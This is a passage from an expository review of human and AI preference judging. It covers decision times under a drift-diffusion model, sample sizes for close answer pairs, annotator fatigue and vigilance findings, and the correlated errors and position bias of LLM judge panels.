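No published study seems to have measured how decision time varies with a known quality gap between AI answers. The nearest evidence is *Tracing How Annotators Think*, in which 300 people judged 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. The screen blurred all the text except the words under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could track what each person read. People went back and forth between the two answers in about 18% of trials, and this behavior was associated with disagreement. Judges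 who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for those who agreed.

Ordinary re-reading, by contrast, was more common when people agreed with each other. People returned to some part of the text in 54% of trials. Of those who re-read, 74% went back last to the answer they then chose, which looks more like a final check than hesitation. A developer who treats all re-reading as a sign of doubt would discount some of the more dependable verdicts.

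The differences are in the direction the model predicts, but disagreement is only a rough sign of a close pair, because people with firm, opposite tastes also disagree. Several people who tried the blurred screen in a pilot said it also slowed their reading. How similar the two answers were in meaning did not affect re-reading.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found no relationship between agreement and the time taken to label. Three people classified the sentiment of tweets, and the time between successive labels was nearly identical whether all three agreed, two agreed, or none did. Classifying one tweet differs from comparing two answers, but the result suggests that the time spent reading and clicking can easily hide any difference in decision time.

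### How many judgments it takes

Suppose the better of two answers wins a share p of verdicts. With n independent verdicts, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level, the true advantage, p − 0.5, must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives roughly

n = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

Halving a small advantage therefore quadruples the number of judgments needed. The table uses a slightly more exact formula and converts the counts into working hours. One column uses the 419 seconds for two long answers, and the other uses 1.92 minutes, the median time lawyers took for a comparison in *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

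| Share for the better answer | Gap in JNDs (Case V) | Judgments | Hours at 1.92 minutes each | Hours at 419 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.00 | 29 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 0.38 | 194 | 6.2 | 23 |
| 55% | 0.19 | about 780 | 25 | 91 |
| 52.5% | 0.09 | about 3,140 | 100 | 365 |

The number of judgments grows 27-fold from the first row to the third. Under the drift-diffusion model, each judgment takes less than 10% longer, so nearly all of the increase in total judging time comes from the number of judgments.

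The same arithmetic applies to two systems compared over many prompts. Among the new versions of Meta's social chatbot, confirming the largest advantage over a predecessor (52.5%) takes about 3,140 comparisons, and confirming the smallest (50.2%) takes about 490,000. An advantage of 0.2 percentage points may not be worth that many comparisons to anyone.

Developers can use fewer verdicts by not fixing the number in advance. The drift-diffusion model suggests collecting verdicts until one answer leads by a set margin. If the better answer wins 55% of verdicts and the developer stops at a lead of 15, the leader is the better answer 95% of the time, and the comparison takes 136 verdicts on average. With a number fixed in advance, the same accuracy would take about 280. If the answers are exactly equal, the rule stops after an average of 225 verdicts and picks one at random, so a developer who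 needs to recognise ties would also have to limit the number of verdicts.

### What lawyers achieved in two minutes

JudgmentBench shows how much pooling judgments can help. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce documents for 30 legal tasks, with instructions to do excellent, good or intermediate work. Each of 51 lawyers compared three documents in pairs for some tasks and, for others, scored each document against a rubric, a list of specific criteria that experts had written for the task. Scoring a document took a median of 4.73 minutes, more than twice as long as a comparison.

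In a single comparison, a lawyer preferred the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for the rubric scores. The difference widened when the researchers combined all the lawyers' verdicts on each task. The resulting order had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.150 for the rubrics.

Lawyers made an average of 17 comparisons for each task and pair of quality levels. If every verdict were independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. The pooled order was right for 91% of these pairs. The comparisons took about half an hour of lawyers' time per pair.

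However, comparing two unfamiliar documents would presumably take longer than 1.92 minutes. Each lawyer compared the same three documents in all three pairings, so at least one document was familiar by the second comparison. The lawyers also can't have read everything closely. At an ordinary reading speed of around 240 words a minute, a person can read about 460 words in 1.92 minutes, but the typical difference in length between the two documents was nearly 600 words. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may have been quick partly because lawyers used shortcuts, such as preferring the longer document.

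### Why close pairs tell the most about size

Each verdict on a close pair is nearly a coin toss, so close pairs are an inefficient way to find out which answer is better. But statisticians who want to estimate how much better it is often regard close pairs, correctly, as the most informative.

Once nearly all verdicts favor one answer, further verdicts can hardly distinguish a large gap between the answers from a very large one. If the gap grows from 0 to 0.5 units of comparison noise, the share of verdicts for the better answer rises from 50% to 69%. With 100 verdicts, the standard error at 50% is 5 percentage points, so the change is nearly four standard errors. If the gap grows from 2 to 2.5, the share rises only from 97.7% to 99.4%, a change barely larger than the standard error at 97.7%, which is about 1.5 points.

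Fisher information measures how precisely one verdict pins down the gap. For a gap g under Thurstone's law, it is

φ(g)² / (Φ(g)(1 − Φ(g)))

where φ(g) is the height of the bell curve at g, and Φ(g) is the share of verdicts for the better answer. The standard error of the estimated gap is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so it shrinks as verdicts accumulate.

| Gap, in comparison noise | Information per verdict | Standard error after 100 verdicts | Gap divided by standard error |
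|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.13 (a 55% share) | 0.63 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 7.2 |

The second and third columns show how precisely the size of a gap can be estimated, and the estimates are most precise for close pairs. The last column concerns the gap's sign, which tells us which answer is better. After 100 verdicts, a gap of 0.13 is estimated more precisely than any wider gap, but its standard error is as large as the gap itself, so nobody can be confident which answer is better. The size of a gap of 2 is much less certain, but there is no doubt about its sign.

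This was already implicit in the 1927 paper. Thurstone warned that observed shares of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable, and he weighted each pair by the same expression when fitting a scale. The weights are 0.07 and 0.63, so a verdict on the 55% pair counts nearly nine times as much. He left the dispersions out of the weights because they are unknown at that stage. If they were included, a pair with twice the comparison noise would get a quarter of the weight, so a close pair of ambiguous answers may provide less information than a more widely separated pair of unambiguous ones.

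A developer's choice of pairs depends on the purpose. Someone deciding which of two versions to release needs to know which is better, and that takes more judgments when the answers are close. A reward model has to score many answers on one scale, and judgments of close pairs help determine how far apart the scores should be. Deliberately choosing pairs with large gaps in quality gives cleaner labels but provides less information about those distances.

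Close pairs take longer to judge, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) points out that this could reduce the information they give per unit of time. In the drift-diffusion model, the loss is too small to matter. With barriers at 1, a choice between equal answers gives nearly twice as much information about the drift, per unit of decision time, as a choice at a drift of 1. Including reading time favours close pairs further, because every pair has to be read.

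### Response times as a free measurement

If slow decisions indicate close pairs, a clock could measure the strength of a preference at no extra cost. Choices alone cannot separate a wide gap from a cautious judge, because their odds depend only on the product am. A judge with a drift of 0.5 and barriers at 1 is right 73% of the time, and so is a judge with a drift of 0.25 and barriers at 2. But the second takes four times as long on average. If each choice counts as +1 or −1, then

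average choice ÷ average decision time = m/a

Several preference-learning methods are based on this ratio. It shows how much timing the judgment can add for a given pair. When the barriers are known to be at 1, the information about the drift is as follows.

| Drift m | From the choice alone | From the choice and its time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
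| 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Adding response times increases the information from a comparison nearly sevenfold when the preference is strong, but adds nothing when the answers are equal. Response times can therefore help most when the winner is already obvious, because they show how strong the preference is. The 2024 study's own theory and simulations led to the same conclusion.

Evidence with real response times comes mostly from simple choices. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) used an experiment on choices over time, such as between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 choices by each person and predicted 40 more, with an average error rate of 6%. Predictions were better with response times than without. Such options take moments to read, so the recorded time is mostly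 decision time. The study of bandits, which are programs that learn by choosing what to ask next, also fitted its models to three sets of real choices and response times. When it then simulated the learning, using response times reduced errors in finding each person's best option.

For AI output, the gains from using response times have so far been shown largely in simulation. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) proved that errors in a simple reward model grow exponentially with the strength of preferences when it learns from choices alone, but much more slowly when it also learns from response times. They tested the method on real AI-generated images from a public collection, but used a scoring model in place of human judges and generated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model. The method did better than training on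 choices alone, as expected when the data are generated under its own assumptions. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time needed to take in a pair is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It sorts comparisons by response time only within groups, such as comparisons by one judge, so that slow readers are never compared with fast ones. It then trains the reward model to give faster decisions larger score gaps. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The gain was smallest when the response times came from the drift-diffusion model, where accuracy rose from 76.3% to 77.7%.

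They also tried real times from MultiPref, a collection of verdicts on AI answers, and grouped the comparisons by judge and text length. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, this did worse than ignoring the times.

| Measure of preference strength | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random numbers | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Judge's own rating, slight or clear | 53.2% |
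| Agreement among four judges | 55.6% |

The real response times were no more useful than random numbers, probably because, as Kaufmann and colleagues suggest, they included the time judges spent rating other qualities and justifying their choices. Timing only the choice itself might work better, though the drift-diffusion model gives little reason to expect much improvement on close pairs.

Agreement matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, but measuring it takes four verdicts per pair. Seventy pairs therefore require 280 judgments, compared with 100 for the ordinary model.

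Differences in caution also make response times hard to interpret. A judge may be slow because the pair is close, which goes with lower accuracy, or because the judge is careful, which goes with higher accuracy. In JudgmentBench, comparisons in the slower half of evaluations favoured the better document 70.8% of the time, against 64.9% in the faster half. Someone who took slowness as a sign of a close pair would therefore have put more trust in the less accurate half. Grouping comparisons by judge accounts for lasting differences in caution, but not for reduced effort late in a session. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead averages over several judges and assumes they share the same preferences. Using several judges gives up much of the saving that made response times attractive.

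### What more judgments cannot remove

All these counts assume that errors cancel out, but lapses cancel only in part. If judges lapse on 10% of comparisons and then guess at random, a 55% share falls to 54.5%, and finding the better answer takes about 970 judgments instead of 780. Lapses distort the estimated size of the gap more. Unless the fitted curve includes a lapse rate, a gap of 2 units of comparison noise will look like a gap of 1.47, however many verdicts the developer collects.

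Response bias can reverse the result. If judges pick the first of two equal answers 55% of the time, an answer that should win 53% of verdicts will win only 48% if it always comes second. After 10,000 verdicts the standard error is half a percentage point, so the developer will be confident that the worse answer is better. Timing the judges would hardly help to reveal the bias. In the drift-diffusion model, it amounts to starting a tenth of the way from the midpoint to one barrier, which shortens decisions between equal answers by 1%.

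Showing each answer first in half of the comparisons almost completely removes the error caused by position. *Tracing How Annotators Think* randomized the positions and found no preference for either position. A bias towards a feature of the answer is harder to remove, because the feature stays with the answer wherever it appears.

For example, more verdicts on JudgmentBench's original pairs could not have revealed the effect of length, because the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of them. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons, with the excellent document unchanged and the weaker one replaced by a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's share of the verdicts fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

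If length helps a document exactly as much as it hurts its shorter rival, the two shares imply that the excellent document would win 57% of the time at equal length. At 70.3%, 46 judgments are enough to find the better document, but at 57% about 400 are needed. The 57% figure is rough, with a margin of error from just under 51% to 63%. Some of the advantage of longer documents may also be real, because legal work often needs detail, and rewriting the weaker document may have improved it in other ways. To separate these explanations, a study would need documents whose length and substance vary independently, and enough judgments to detect the smaller gap.

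## How fatigue changes judgments over a session

Ranking two close answers can take hundreds of judgments, and the calculations so far assume that a judge's last verdict is as reliable as the first. That is doubtful when the judge has been reading AI answers for hours. Thurstone's law has no term for time, so predicting the effect of fatigue requires an added assumption about what changes in the judge.

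### What counts as fatigue

Fatigue here means a change in performance caused by time spent on the task, whether or not the judge feels tired. It is hard to isolate because practice, boredom and motivation also change during a session. Practice counteracts fatigue, so a judge can get better at telling answers apart while also losing attention more often. Boredom depends on how repetitive the material is, so a bored judge should recover when the prompts become more interesting. An unmotivated judge could still do the work well but no longer thinks it worth the effort, so a bonus should help at once.

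Motivation probably accounts for part of the decline that people call fatigue. *Advances in vigilance research*, an editorial on sustained attention (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), describes two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline in performance over time.

Session length is also a poor measure of effort. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people compared pairs of responses as text or as audio. Audio sessions averaged 47 minutes and text sessions 27, but people rated the two about equally difficult, at roughly 2.5 out of 5.

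### Four assumptions about a tired judge

Suppose a rested judge picks the better answer 69% of the time on a close pair and 98% of the time on an easy one. In Thurstone's model, these rates correspond to quality gaps of 0.5 and 2 units of comparison noise. The table shows what happens under four assumptions about fatigue. The decision times exclude reading time and come from a drift-diffusion model with the same starting accuracy.

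| Change in the judge | Close pair | Easy pair | Decision times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 98% | Unchanged |
| 25% more comparison noise | 66% | 95% | 2% longer on the close pair, 19% longer on the easy one |
| Lapses on 10% of comparisons | 67% | 93% | Some times unrelated to the pair |
| Decision barriers a fifth lower | 66% | 95% | 35% shorter on the close pair, 24% shorter on the easy one |
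| Bias towards the first answer | 67% | 96% | Shorter when choosing the first answer, longer when choosing the second |

Extra noise makes the psychometric function less steep, lapses pull its ends towards 50%, and response bias shifts the curve sideways. The judge in the table's last row picks the first of two equal answers 69% of the time. On the close pair, this judge is right 84% of the time when the better answer comes first and 50% when it comes second. The table shows the average of the two orders.

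Lower barriers and noisier impressions both reduce accuracy, so only decision times can distinguish them. A judge who hurries lowers the barriers and decides faster. Noisier impressions make decisions slightly slower if the judge raises the barriers as the noise increases, to stay equally cautious. If the barriers stay where they are, the noise carries the total to one of them sooner, so a judge who speeds up has not necessarily become less careful.

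Easy pairs help to tell noise from lapses. On the close pair, the two predictions differ by less than 2 percentage points, so an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% level would take about 6,200 verdicts. The easy pair would take about 1,800. On a very easy pair, with a gap of 3 units, the noisier judge is right 99.2% of the time and the lapsing judge 94.9%, and about 70 verdicts are enough. Developers who want to know why their judges are getting worse should therefore include some pairs with an obvious winner, even though these reveal little about the answers.

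### Evidence from watching for rare signals

Most research on time on task concerns vigilance, the ability to keep watching for occasional signals. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people missed more signals the longer they watched, an effect now called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

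Researchers have argued since the 1960s about why people miss more signals as a session goes on. Their sensitivity may fall, which in Thurstone's terms means more comparison noise, or they may demand stronger evidence before reporting a signal, which is a form of response bias. In a 1970s review, John Swets found that people consistently became stricter, and that this often explained the whole decline. Where sensitivity did fall, it fell by about 20%, which is what 25% more noise would produce. A 1995 meta-analysis, however, found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of its 138 experimental conditions, by an average of 0.71 standard deviations.

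Lapses could explain some of that apparent loss, because the usual measure of sensitivity doesn't account for guesses. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, avoided this problem by varying the size of the signal and fitting psychometric functions. They had 356 people watch pairs of small marks on a noisy screen and report when the marks were unusually far apart. Over time people lapsed more often and became more reluctant to report a signal. But there was decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, even though the researchers had chosen a fast pace and a noisy display to encourage one.

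A related experiment used numbers instead of marks, which brings it slightly closer to reading. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, analysed data from 180 people who saw four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes. They had to press a key if the numbers seemed to come from malicious network activity, which produced higher values on average. The model gives the probability of a key press as

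(1 − L) Φ((x − c) ÷ τ) + Lh

Here x is the average of the four numbers, c is the person's cutoff, and τ is the noise in the person's estimate of the average. L is the lapse rate, and h is the chance of pressing the key during a lapse. Between the first four minutes and the last four, L rose from about 5% to 7%, but τ fell from 8.7 to 8.0, perhaps because of practice. The share of signals that people reported hardly changed, so someone looking only at that share would have missed both effects.

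These tasks differ greatly from judging AI answers. Their signals are rare and about 40 items appear each minute, whereas a judge may spend several minutes on one pair. Reluctance to report a rare signal also has no obvious equivalent when a judge must choose between two answers shown in random order. Lapses in attention are more likely than this reluctance to affect judges of AI answers, since attention can drift during any long task.

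The 1995 meta-analysis allows a rough guess about sensitivity. Its closest category to comparing two texts on a screen is tasks with symbolic material in which everything needed for the decision is visible at once. The predicted loss of sensitivity for these tasks was near zero at the slowest pace and about 0.5 standard deviations at the fastest. Judging answers is slow work, so the near-zero figure seems more relevant, but only one of the 31 conditions in this category had a slow pace. A judge who compares the second answer with a memory of the first is arguably doing a different kind of task, one that relies on memory. The average loss for symbolic tasks of that kind was about 0.77, across eight conditions.

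Organisations that test picture quality keep sessions short to limit fatigue. BT.500, the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation for judging television pictures, sets a limit of about half an hour. The limit is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how quickly judgments deteriorate, and it may not suit written answers, because people take in a picture much faster than a page of text.

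### Judges of essays, tweets and stories

Comparing essays is much closer to comparing AI answers. In *Judges' views on pairwise Comparative Judgement and Rank Ordering*, Walland (2022) interviewed and surveyed 15 English examiners after each had compared 100 pairs of essays. About half found this less demanding than ordinary marking. But the examiners said it became more demanding when the essays were similar in standard, and one called it "more mentally tiring" than marking because it meant keeping many aspects of two essays in mind.

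Some examiners complained of boredom because the same essays kept reappearing in new pairs. One said that towards the end it was a treat to read an unfamiliar essay. Others worried that they were deciding too quickly, sometimes after a paragraph or two. One of them occasionally spent a few more minutes on a pair but reached the same verdict. These are the examiners' own accounts, and Walland did not measure whether their later verdicts were worse.

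*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, the study of tweets, tracked three student labellers over roughly ten weeks as they worked through about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4–1.5 during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with the clearest increase in two of the three students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling automatically.

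That is plausible, but the runs alone are weak evidence. About 42% of the tweets in the finished dataset are negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive. Labels in those proportions would form runs averaging about 1.6 if their order were random, and a batch with more neutral tweets would produce longer runs even if the students were attentive. The test would work better for pairwise comparisons. If the order of the answers is random, an attentive and unbiased judge's verdicts of "first" and "second" should form runs that average two, however close the pairs are, so longer runs would suggest inattention or bias.

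The students also became faster, with the largest gain between the first and second batches, when their agreement held steady. Their agreement fell most sharply, from 82 to 64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after their speed had levelled off. A developer who monitored only the students' speed would have missed this drop.

Fatigue within a session may explain little of this decline. The later batches coincided with tests and the end of term, and the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that people working at the same time share a similar frame of mind. The students may also have talked about the tweets, although the software hid their labels from each other.

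*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a study in which seven students each compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories within a week. The stories were about 500 words long, and the students gave six verdicts on each pair. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. An earlier version of the paper gives a median of 5.2 minutes across all comparisons, so a typical student would have needed about five hours for all 60 pairs. Each student's pace was steady throughout. Four students reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one said fatigue would have changed the verdicts and two said "maybe".

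The steady pace is evidence that the students did not start to rush, but their judgments may still have become noisier or their lapses more frequent. The study did not test whether verdicts got worse. Agreement would have been a poor test anyway, because two students agreed on the better story only 51.9% of the time, barely above chance. If every student had begun to lapse on a tenth of the pairs, that figure would have fallen only to about 51.5%. Three pairs did get a unanimous verdict on overall preference or another quality, and more pairs like those, spread through the week, would have made a better check.

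One direct estimate for AI answers comes from *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), which proposes a new way of recording preferences. Judgment quality fell by 0.08 an hour when judges chose between two answers, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 when they used the new method. Each method had only five judges, so the differences could easily come from the judges rather than the methods.

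### Changes that judges share

Collecting more verdicts can average out the random errors of tired judges, but not a change that pushes many judges in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work could cause such a change, for example by making judges prefer answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. They focus mainly on distress, which can come from reading about violence or self-harm and from poor working conditions, but their argument would also apply to tiredness if being tired changed which answers judges prefer.

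If a fraction f of the labels come from judges in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the share of labels for that kind of answer rises by fδ. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, equivalent to about a ninth of a JND.

Judges who work under the same conditions also provide less independent information than their number suggests. If judges work in groups of n and verdicts within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of judges is the total number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For 1,000 judges in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 48.

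All of these figures are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a method for auditing AI models, but no measurements of judges. Their planned pilot study would look for signs of the effect in answers from three versions of an open model, but they acknowledge it could not show whether the judges' state was the cause. A direct test would follow individual judges over time, which requires records that companies rarely publish, such as how long each person had been working and what they had read earlier that day.

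Developers can reduce part of the problem by randomizing when judges see each pair. If judges compare one set of models in the morning and another in the afternoon, the effects of tiredness could be mistaken for a difference between the models. Random order prevents this, but it does not correct for a change in taste that affects all the judges all day.

### Whether close pairs tire judges faster

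The examiners found similar essays more demanding, so a session full of close pairs might tire judges sooner. The effect should be small if fatigue depends only on time spent, because most of that time goes to reading and close pairs take only a little longer, but it could be larger if fatigue depends on mental effort.

Findings from vigilance research conflict on how task difficulty affects the decline in performance over time. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1963 experiment by Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor in which sensitivity fell during the watch whether the signals were easy or hard to detect. It fell even when people made forced choices, so reluctance to report a signal cannot explain the result. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* cites findings that the decline starts earlier in harder tasks. But Gyles and colleagues describe a 1984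 study of judgments about pairs of digits in which performance fell over time with a simple rule and improved with a more complex one. Later experiments did not reproduce the improvement.

Comparing the drop in accuracy between a session of close pairs and a session of easy ones would not show which is more tiring. In the table, a judge who lapses on 10% of comparisons loses about 2 percentage points on the close pair and 5 on the easy one, so the easy session would seem more tiring even if both judges were equally tired. McCarley and colleagues varied both the size of the difference and the time on task, but every session contained the full range of differences. Their design therefore shows how time affects hard and easy trials, but it can't show whether a run of hard trials makes people tire sooner.

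An experiment on AI answers could have each judge complete two 90-minute sessions on different days, one with mostly close pairs and the other with mostly easy ones. The answers should have the same average length in both sessions, and half the judges should start with each kind. At fixed times, both sessions would include the same mix of close test pairs, easy ones and ones with an obvious winner. Any difference in judgments on these test pairs would have to come from what the judge had been doing beforehand.

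Suppose that by the last half hour judges lapse on 2% of comparisons in the easy session and 10% in the close one, and so get about 1% and 5% of the obvious pairs wrong. Detecting that difference would take roughly 300 obvious pairs in each kind of session, or eight for each of 40 judges, and more if a few judges account for most of the lapses. The other test pairs would show whether noise had also grown, but detecting that would take many more verdicts.

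An obvious pair might give the judge a short rest, so the test pairs should be few and far apart. Offering a bonus for accuracy in the last ten minutes would help separate fatigue from lost motivation. If lapses increase only in the close session, developers could mix in easier pairs. If they increase equally in both, shorter sessions would be a better remedy.

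## Whether AI judges share these limits

An AI judge is a language model that compares two answers and picks the better one. Developers usually run each comparison as a separate request, and no information carries over from earlier requests. The judge's reliability should therefore not decline as it makes more comparisons.

The rest of the psychophysical model doesn't depend on fatigue, only on verdicts varying from one occasion to the next, as an AI judge's do. A language model picks each word at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, though in practice many models still vary a little. Rewording the instructions or swapping the order of the two answers can also change the verdict.

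### What makes an AI judge change its verdict

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separated these influences. In one experiment they took 40 pairs of answers with a known winner, combined 48 wordings of the instructions with both orders of the answers, and made four calls for each combination. They measured total disagreement, the chance that two verdicts on the same pair differ when the wording, order and call are all picked at random. It has four parts:

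total disagreement = wording + order + interaction + call

The call part is the chance that two calls disagree when the wording and order stay the same. The interaction part covers order effects that depend on the wording. With only a few calls per wording, chance differences between calls can look like wording effects, so the researchers corrected for this. In a check where all the "wordings" were identical, the uncorrected estimate of the wording effect was 0.041 and the corrected estimate was −0.005, close to the true value of zero.

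The table shows three of the parts for one judge, Qwen3.6-27B.

| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 35.4% | 0.6% |
| Order | 5.5% | 17.8% |
| Wording | 1.1% | 5.4% |

At temperature 0, the judge nearly always gave the same verdict on repeated runs, but the order and wording mattered more. Suppose that at a higher temperature, a judge picks answer A 60% of the time with one wording and 40% with another. At temperature 0, it always picks A with the first wording and never with the second. If the wording is chosen at random for each verdict, two verdicts disagree half the time at either temperature. Lowering the temperature only turns random variation into a fixed effect of the wording, so a perfectly consistent judge may be no more accurate.

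AI judges also differ from each other in lasting ways. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single judge at temperature 1 agreed with itself about 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. By the method used earlier for people, about 10 of the 24 percentage points of disagreement between judges come from lasting differences. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for AI in the German public sector, ran three judges ten times each and found that scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of the same judge.

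### Why repeated calls share errors

Repeated calls use the same trained model, usually with the same instructions, so a model that favours long answers or overlooks a certain kind of error will tend to do so every time. Averaging removes only the part of the error that changes from call to call. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, concludes that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate". In that study, the temperature setting caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between a judge's repeated scores, but barely affected how severely the judge scored.

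The agreement rates from *The Coin Flip Judge?* allow a rough calculation of the loss. If judges are wrong on a share e of pairs, and two verdicts on the same pair disagree with probability d, the correlation between their errors is

1 − d / (2e(1 − e))

If each judge is right 80% of the time, the correlation is 0.56 between two calls to the same judge and 0.25 between two different judges. The formula used earlier for people working under the same conditions converts these correlations into an effective number of independent verdicts.

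| Verdicts collected | Independent judges | Different AI judges | One AI judge, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| No limit | No limit | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Under these assumptions, even a million calls to one judge are worth fewer than two independent verdicts.

### Panels of different models

Measured panels do even worse than the middle column suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. On 1,000 pairs of AI answers from RewardBench, the nine together were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, they were equivalent to 2.18. Changing the wording or raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference to the 2.18 figure, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

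Some shared errors are unavoidable because some items are hard for everyone. After allowing for difficulty, Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would reach about 94% by majority vote on the sentence questions, while the real panel reached 72.0%. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so the calculation could not account for items that are easy for people and hard for AI models.

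People share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten people's labels on questions like these are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the AI panel.

More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on 400 RewardBench pairs. Three leading models from different companies averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much independent information as 1.4 judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised this effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A panel can gain independence by adding judges who are often wrong.

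Adding a new prompt to a group of AI judges seems to help less than adding a new model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

### Whether errors gather on close cases

If AI judges have something like a psychometric function, most changes of verdict on repeated grading should happen on close cases. *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) provides a small example. The model Kimi K3, at temperature 0, graded the same 100 chatbot replies as usable or not in four passes, and rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. Thirteen verdicts changed between the first two passes, all on borderline replies.

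This fits the prediction, though the evidence would be stronger if someone had marked the borderline replies before seeing which verdicts changed. The changes also don't look independent. Since 13 changes lowered the total by 11, twelve replies must have gone from usable to unusable and one the other way. If each change were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would happen about three times in a thousand, or somewhat more often given that these were the most extreme of the four passes. The judge seems to have been stricter throughout the second pass, and grading more replies in that pass would not have averaged this out.

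Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ran a larger test with 60 judges, one for each combination of ten models, three levels of detail in the instructions and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge assessed whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct and saw the official answer to each question. Average accuracy was 96.5%.

| | All 600 answers | 47 ambiguous answers |
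|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy gap between judge models | 1.2 points | 12.7 points |
| Verdicts that differ when only the model changes | 4.1% | 36.5% |

The 47 ambiguous answers make up 8% of the set but account for about 69% of the differing verdicts. The definition partly guarantees this higher disagreement, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff called an answer ambiguous when fewer than 90% of the 60 judges agreed on it. The table cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from the answers really being close calls.

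Feng and colleagues avoid most of this circularity. They measured how strongly Qwen leaned towards the correct answer at temperature 1, then tested it at temperature 0. Each vote combined four calls, two with the answers in one order and two in the other. The share of two-two ties rose by 36.8 percentage points where Qwen had leaned only weakly either way, and by 0.7 points where it had leaned clearly towards the correct answer.

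Nearly all of these ties came from response bias. In 905 of 929 ties at temperature 0, the judge chose the first answer shown in each of the four calls. When the judge's preference between two answers is weaker than its preference for the first position, it picks the first answer every time, so showing the answers in both orders produces a tie. The tie prevents a wrong choice but doesn't show which answer is slightly better. The problem varies between models. For Gemma 4, lowering the temperature raised the share of ties only from 6.9% to 7.8%.

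### What psychometric models show

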